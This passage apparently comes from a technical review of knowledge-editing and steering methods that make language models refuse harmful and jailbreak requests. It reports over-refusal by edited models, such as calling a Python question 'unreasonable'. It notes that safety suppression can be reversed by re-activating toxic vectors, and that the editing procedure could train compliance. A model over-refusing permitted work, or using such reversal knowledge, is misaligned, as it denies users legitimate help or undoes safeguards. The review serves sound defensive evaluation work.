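Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The weights, including those of the toxic vectors, barely changed, and their cosine similarity to the old weights stayed above 0.99. However, the activations of the toxic vectors fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had made many small changes across the layers, which together steer the hidden states away from the regions that trigger those vectors. They could also make the model toxic again by re-activating the vectors.

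#### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues applied this approach to Mistral. They trained a toxicity probe on the Jigsaw comments and used cosine similarity to measure how toxic the weights in the toxic region were before and after each method. SFT and DPO left the region's toxicity almost unchanged but shifted the activations significantly. DINM lowered the region's toxicity by 2.72% and did not shift the activations.

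DINM's activation shift of zero follows from its design. The measured activations are the input to the one matrix that DINM changes, and the model computes them from earlier weights, which DINM freezes. Given the same text, any edit to that matrix would produce a shift of zero, even one that did nothing for safety. Full fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so it will shift the activations somewhat. The difference in activation shift therefore mostly reflects which weights each method was allowed to change.

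The measured 2.72% reduction may have little to do with the kind of harm SafeEdit tests. A probe trained on Jigsaw comments learns to recognize abusive language, but an unsafe answer in SafeEdit can be a polite plan for stealing a painting. A model could swear less and still be just as likely to write that plan.

It is also unclear whether 2.72% is large or small. Training a matrix to produce refusals will change its similarity to many directions, and the paper does not report the change for a random direction or one unrelated to safety. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that tiny weight changes can more than halve a model's toxicity score, so the small number does not refute the claim, but it does not show that the change in this direction caused the refusals.

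One could test that by restoring only the part of the edited matrix that lies along the probe's direction and checking whether the harmful answers return. One could also remove that part from the original matrix and check whether the model starts to refuse. Wang and colleagues ran no causal test of this kind. They describe the mechanism as hypothetical, and in the paper's abstract they say only that SFT and DPO "may merely suppress" the activations of toxic parameters. They are less consistent on the project page, where they introduce the finding with "we conclude" but write "we speculate" a few sentences later.

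#### Later evidence on DPO

The bypass account of DPO has since proved incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested it on four models, including Mistral-7B and the GPT-2 model from the earlier study. Andrew Lee, the first author of that study, is also a co-author of this one.

They used activation patching, which changes only selected activations in a model. In the original model, they set the activations of the supposedly toxic neurons to the average values those neurons had after DPO. If DPO worked by reducing these neurons' activations, the patched model should have become about as non-toxic as the DPO model.

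In Mistral, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191, but patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe lowered it only to 0.455, which is 16.5% of DPO's effect. The share was 24% in GPT-2, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. So the original explanation works best on GPT-2, the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed it, but still leaves out about three quarters of the effect there.

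Yang and colleagues found the rest spread thinly across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all feed-forward neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. The neurons that contributed less fall into four groups, according to whether their vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups lowered Mistral's score to 0.138, below DPO's score, probably because the patch left out the neurons whose contribution DPO had increased. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same patch reached 0.278, slightly higher than DPO's 0.241.

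Adjusting the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's vector, also reduced toxicity without DPO. This brought Mistral's toxicity score to 0.125, with a modest loss in how well its text matched Wikipedia continuations. The effect of such small, widespread changes suggests that toxicity does not depend on a single region of the network.

These results support part of Wang and colleagues' account of DPO. The feed-forward vectors again kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 to their old values, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". But they count against the idea that DPO works mainly by steering around one toxic region. Yang and colleagues did not study DINM, so we can't tell from these results whether it erases anything.

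Yang and colleagues' method has some of the same limits as Wang and colleagues' analysis. It too relies on a Jigsaw probe, and it measures toxic continuations of short prompts, not compliance with harmful requests. It also treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, a neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, which made the four groups hard to define.

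Other researchers have nevertheless begun to cite the contrast between bypassing and erasing as an established result. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* that Wang and colleagues' analysis "demonstrates" it. Surana and colleagues did not test DINM themselves. Their experiments replicate DExperts, which adjusts a model's word choices as it writes.

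## How an edit goes wrong and how to detect it

An edited model can get a high defense score even if it repeats one sentence endlessly or refuses harmless requests, because SafeEdit's safety scores penalize neither fault.

### Repetition

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* includes examples of an edited model repeating itself. After the edit on the stolen-art query, Mistral answered that query with one sentence about the law and its consequences, repeated three times. When asked how to manipulate stocks, it apologized and then repeatedly said that this was illegal and unethical. The paper's appendix marks all five of Mistral's answers as safe, which is fair because none of them would help someone commit a crime. The paper also acknowledges that models edited with DINM struggle to write fluently and often repeat sentences.

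Those answers at least contain a refusal, but a stronger edit can destroy that too. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* gives an example in which the model answers a question about hacking an ATM with only the word "Car", repeated over and over. The paper calls it pseudo-detoxification when a classifier labels such output safe.

SafeEdit's fluency score does not reliably detect looping answers. The sentence that Mistral repeated has 15 words, so the answer contains only 15 different pairs of adjacent words however long it runs, and its score settles near log₂ 15, or about 3.9. A good refusal of 16 different words also has 15 pairs and gets about the same score. Dividing the number of different pairs by the total gives a better check. The good refusal scores 1, while 20 repetitions of the 15-word sentence score 15/299, or about 0.05.

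The robustness paper uses a detector for repetitive answers that works on tokens, so it can handle many languages. It flags an answer if one token dominates it, if repeated n-grams cover much of it, or if it ends in a run of nearly identical tokens. The detector is meant to catch only extreme cases, so it may miss milder loops. The paper then replaces defense success with a count of failures, which adds unsafe answers and repetitive ones.

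#### Choosing the strength of the edit

In the first experiment, DINM edited six models using 50 SafeEdit items, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and ten steps. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced little except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable degeneration.

These are the original settings for LLaMA2, so the Mistral result shows the danger of copying settings from one model to another. It is not a re-test of the published Mistral edit.

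The authors next tried five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, with 1 to 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition, with both DINM and FT-M, the single-layer fine-tuning method. Qwen2-7B was again the exception under DINM, but FT-M made it repeat itself too. They then used the failure count to choose DINM's settings for each model.

| | Original paper | Tuned on failures |
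|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁴, 10 steps | 1 × 10⁻⁴, 14 steps |
| Mistral-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 10 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2 steps |
| Llama3-8B | – | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 6 steps |
| Ministral-8B | – | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 12 steps |
| Qwen2-7B | – | 5 × 10⁻⁴, 13 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 5 × 10⁻⁴, 13 steps |

The later paper also concludes that small learning rates fail to detoxify Mistral in any meaningful way. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper's defense success of 95.41 at a rate of 10⁻⁵. The later paper's sweep included that rate with ten steps, but the paper does not explain the difference. Using different judges, RoBERTa in the original and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the later one, may account for some of the difference.

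The tuned Mistral setting is closer to the original than it looks. With an Adam-type optimizer, each step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on the total change. That product is 10⁻⁴ for both Mistral settings. For Llama2, tuning reduced this product from 5 × 10⁻³ to 1.4 × 10⁻³.

The remedy for repetition is to tune the settings for each model separately and judge them by the failures they produce. This may not be enough, because the English results on a test set that mixed SafeEdit with another benchmark differed from those seen during tuning.

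### Over-refusal

An edited model can also become too cautious. When Wang and colleagues asked their edited models which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the models usually apologized and said they had no opinions or biases. Wang and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the models had learned to answer everything in the style of the edit example.

*Adaptive Detoxification* added a score for this problem, defense locality (DL). It compares the answers to harmless requests before and after the edit:

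DL = average over harmless requests q of Sim( f_W′([S; q]), f_W([S; q]) )

S is a safety prompt placed before the request. A small language model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and Sim measures how similar the two vectors are. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100. WISE is an editor that keeps its changes in a separate copy of the weights, and ToxEdit is the paper's own method.

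| | FT-L | WISE | DINM | ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 64.65 | 61.41 | 3.92 | 95.36 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 76.01 | 75.01 | 13.55 | 98.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 95.40 | 82.89 | 66.16 | 94.62 |

DINM does very badly on the two LLaMA models. In the paper's examples, the edited LLaMA2 rejects a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript as "unreasonable", and the edited LLaMA3 apologizes repeatedly when asked what food to give a sick girlfriend.

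Some of this damage is repetition as well as refusal. In the paper's fluency test on harmless requests, LLaMA3's score falls from 7.89 to 1.20 after a DINM edit. Any readable refusal would score higher than 1.20, which is the score of an answer that cycles through about two n-grams (2^1.20 is 2.3).

LLaMA3's result may partly reflect a poorly chosen learning rate. The paper took its baseline settings from the original papers, but the DINM paper has no settings for LLaMA3, and in the robustness tests LLaMA2's settings made LLaMA3 produce repetitive text. A poor learning rate is a less likely explanation for LLaMA2's score of 13.55, because the original settings were made for that model.

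The older side-effect tests did not detect any of this. After the DINM edit, LLaMA3's TriviaQA accuracy fell only from 64.83 to 62.98, and its summarization score barely changed. This may be because the locality test puts a safety prompt before each request and the older tests do not. A tester should therefore use the prompts that the finished model will run with.

Locality is also an imperfect measure, because an edited model can give a good answer that differs from the old one. The similarity between two answers that the unedited model gives to the same request is a useful baseline. Counting refusals directly also helps, as does including harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the paper's example of a question about how to aim a slingshot better.

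#### ToxEdit's remedy

ToxEdit keeps the original matrix and edits a copy of it. A classifier labels each request as harmful or harmless based on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at a middle layer. Requests labeled harmful go through the edited copy and all others go through the original, so a harmless request should get its usual answer.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. Each layer has its own classifier, trained on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and the method uses the most accurate one. Layers 10 to 15 worked best. The edit resembles DINM's but omits the KL term.

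In an ablation on LLaMA3, removing ToxEdit's classifier and sending every request through the edited matrix reduced locality from 95.36 to 6.71, while the average DG score rose slightly, from 98.55 to 99.29. ToxEdit's edit is therefore about as destructive as DINM's, and the model stays useful only because most requests never reach the edited matrix.

This remedy removes much of the appeal of editing with one example. A smaller classifier trained on 1,000 prompts from other sources still gave nearly perfect detoxification, but locality dropped to about 65. The training prompts also need to include jailbreaks. Without them, DG otherAQ fell from 98.74 to 74.40, so a style of attack the classifier does not recognize could probably get through.

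The paper reports LLaMA2 safety scores for DINM that match those in the original paper to the second decimal place, so the paper is not an independent replication of DINM's safety results.

### Results that depend on the judge

Dong and colleagues re-tested DINM while evaluating DSCD, their method for adjusting word choices during generation. They used the RoBERTa classifier on some models, GPT-4o on others, and both on LLaMA2.

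| Model | Judge | DS, unedited | DS, DINM | DG otherAQ, unedited | DG otherAQ, DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | RoBERTa | 51.90 | 98.71 | 46.67 | 89.43 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | GPT-4o | 25.71 | 65.31 | 45.71 | 42.86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | RoBERTa | 49.26 | 89.07 | 35.93 | 51.00 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o | 32.65 | 81.63 | 20.41 | 59.18 |

With the RoBERTa judge, LLaMA2 exceeds its original DG otherAQ score of 77.54, but Mistral scores 51.00, down from 93.59 in the original paper. The edited Mistral still did well on new questions inside the familiar attack prompt (88.89), so the edit had mostly made it resist that one prompt.

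The GPT-4o results for LLaMA2 are more worrying, because DINM's gain on new attacks disappears. However, the percentages suggest samples of only about 35 answers from the unedited model and 49 from the edited one, so the comparison could miss a real gain of nearly 20 points. With the RoBERTa judge, the gain was 43 points.

The two groups disagree about which judge to trust. Dong and colleagues argue that RoBERTa recognizes only certain words and does not understand the answer. The SafeEdit paper had argued that models like GPT-4 misjudge replies that adopt a jailbreak's tone without giving forbidden advice. Only human labels can settle this, and neither paper reports them for these answers.

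In the robustness paper, two annotators labelled Qwen2-7B's answers to check Gemini's judgments, and Gemini agreed with them on at least 95% of the answers. But Qwen2-7B had the least degeneration of the six models, so the check provides little evidence of how well Gemini judges broken output.

### Several edits in one model

A developer who edits a deployed model after each new attack needs the earlier edits to keep working after later ones. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* tests this by applying DINM to ten SafeEdit instances in sequence, with each edit made to the model produced by the previous one. After every edit, the model is tested on all ten instances.

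Failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became highly repetitive. Ministral-8B stayed coherent but gave more unsafe answers, which suggests the edits interfered with one another. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits.

The experiment used only ten test items and one random order of edits. Its settings were tuned on single edits, and ten edits of that strength may change the matrix too much. Weaker edits, or one edit on several examples together, might do better. Wang and colleagues left both sequential and batch editing for future work. For now, a tester should rerun the full set of checks after every edit, including the queries from earlier edits.

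### Other languages

The same authors translated 100 test items into eight languages: Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first tested each edited model in the language used for the edit. Only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently across all nine languages, including English. With DINM, the other models did much worse in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Hindi, and the edit made Ministral less safe in some languages.

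Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the models in the other languages, again with the exception of Qwen2-7B with DINM. The human labels give exact counts of unsafe answers per 100 for that model.

| | Unedited | DINM | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and test in English | 88 | 3 | 29 |
| Edit and test in Chinese | 90 | 3 | 82 |
| Edit in English, test in Chinese | 90 | 2 | 41 |

Oddly, with FT-M, an English edit protected the model against Chinese attacks better than a Chinese edit did. Editing separately in every language is therefore not reliable, even where it is practical, so developers have to test each language they intend to support.

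### Other ways to edit or steer a model

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) returns to the approach of ROME and MEMIT, which need a named subject. In place of a named subject, it uses the harmful words in a query, such as "bomb", which GPT-4 identifies. The method finds the activations for those words and changes the second feed-forward matrices of layers 7 and 8 so that the words lead to a fixed refusal. To limit over-refusal, it also penalizes changes to the model's answer when someone only asks what the word means.

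DELMAN used 200 harmful queries and cut the average success rate of three kinds of attack on Llama2-7B from 23.2% to 0.1%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.89 to 6.31. Four consecutive edits, each on a different category of harm, did not undo one another. The evaluation used neither SafeEdit nor DINM, so these figures can't be compared with the ones above. Because DELMAN is tied to particular words, it is probably weaker against requests that avoid them.

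ZJUNLP, the group behind DINM, has since tried steering the model without changing its weights. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) add a vector to the model's hidden states while it writes. The simplest vector is the difference between the hidden states for safe and unsafe answers. Steering uses the direction of this difference, while DINM uses its length to choose which layer to edit.

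Steering Target Atoms first breaks the hidden states into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state using only a few features. It then builds a steering vector from the features that are stronger and more frequent in safe answers than in unsafe ones. The table shows the percentage of SafeEdit attacks that each model resisted.

| | No defense | Handwritten safety prompt | Simple difference | Steering Target Atoms |
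|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 62.30 | 72.52 | 85.78 | 89.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 70.37 | 78.74 | 91.48 | 95.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.78 | 63.70 | 68.67 | 70.81 |

The simple difference does nearly as well as the new method, so most of the gain comes from steering itself. The new method also makes the models somewhat worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Gemma falls from 75.66 to 71.65 and Llama from 43.97 to 39.35. A developer can turn steering down or off at any time, but anyone who runs an openly released model can also leave it out.

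An edit stays in the weights, but later fine-tuning could weaken it by changing the same matrix. DELMAN's four successive edits do not test this, because ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer. The same editing procedure would train the model to comply with harmful requests if it were given an unsafe target answer.

### Checks to run, in order

The cheapest checks come first, so that a bad edit fails early.

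1. Test the unedited model with the suffix prompt and record its scores. The edit has to improve on these.
2. Make the edit and read about 50 answers to harmful queries. If none is bad, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.
3. Run a repetition detector on all the answers. Count each unsafe or repetitive answer as one failure, and weaken the edit if loops appear.
4. Send harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, with the same prompts that users will get. Count the refusals and compare the answers with the unedited model's.
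5. Test new questions with new attack prompts. Use two different judges and have people label a sample, especially where the judges disagree.
6. Repeat the edit with other examples. Three LLaMA2 edits in the original paper's appendix had average safety scores of 84.32, 87.53 and 92.84.
7. Test every language the model will serve.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 after any further edit or fine-tuning.
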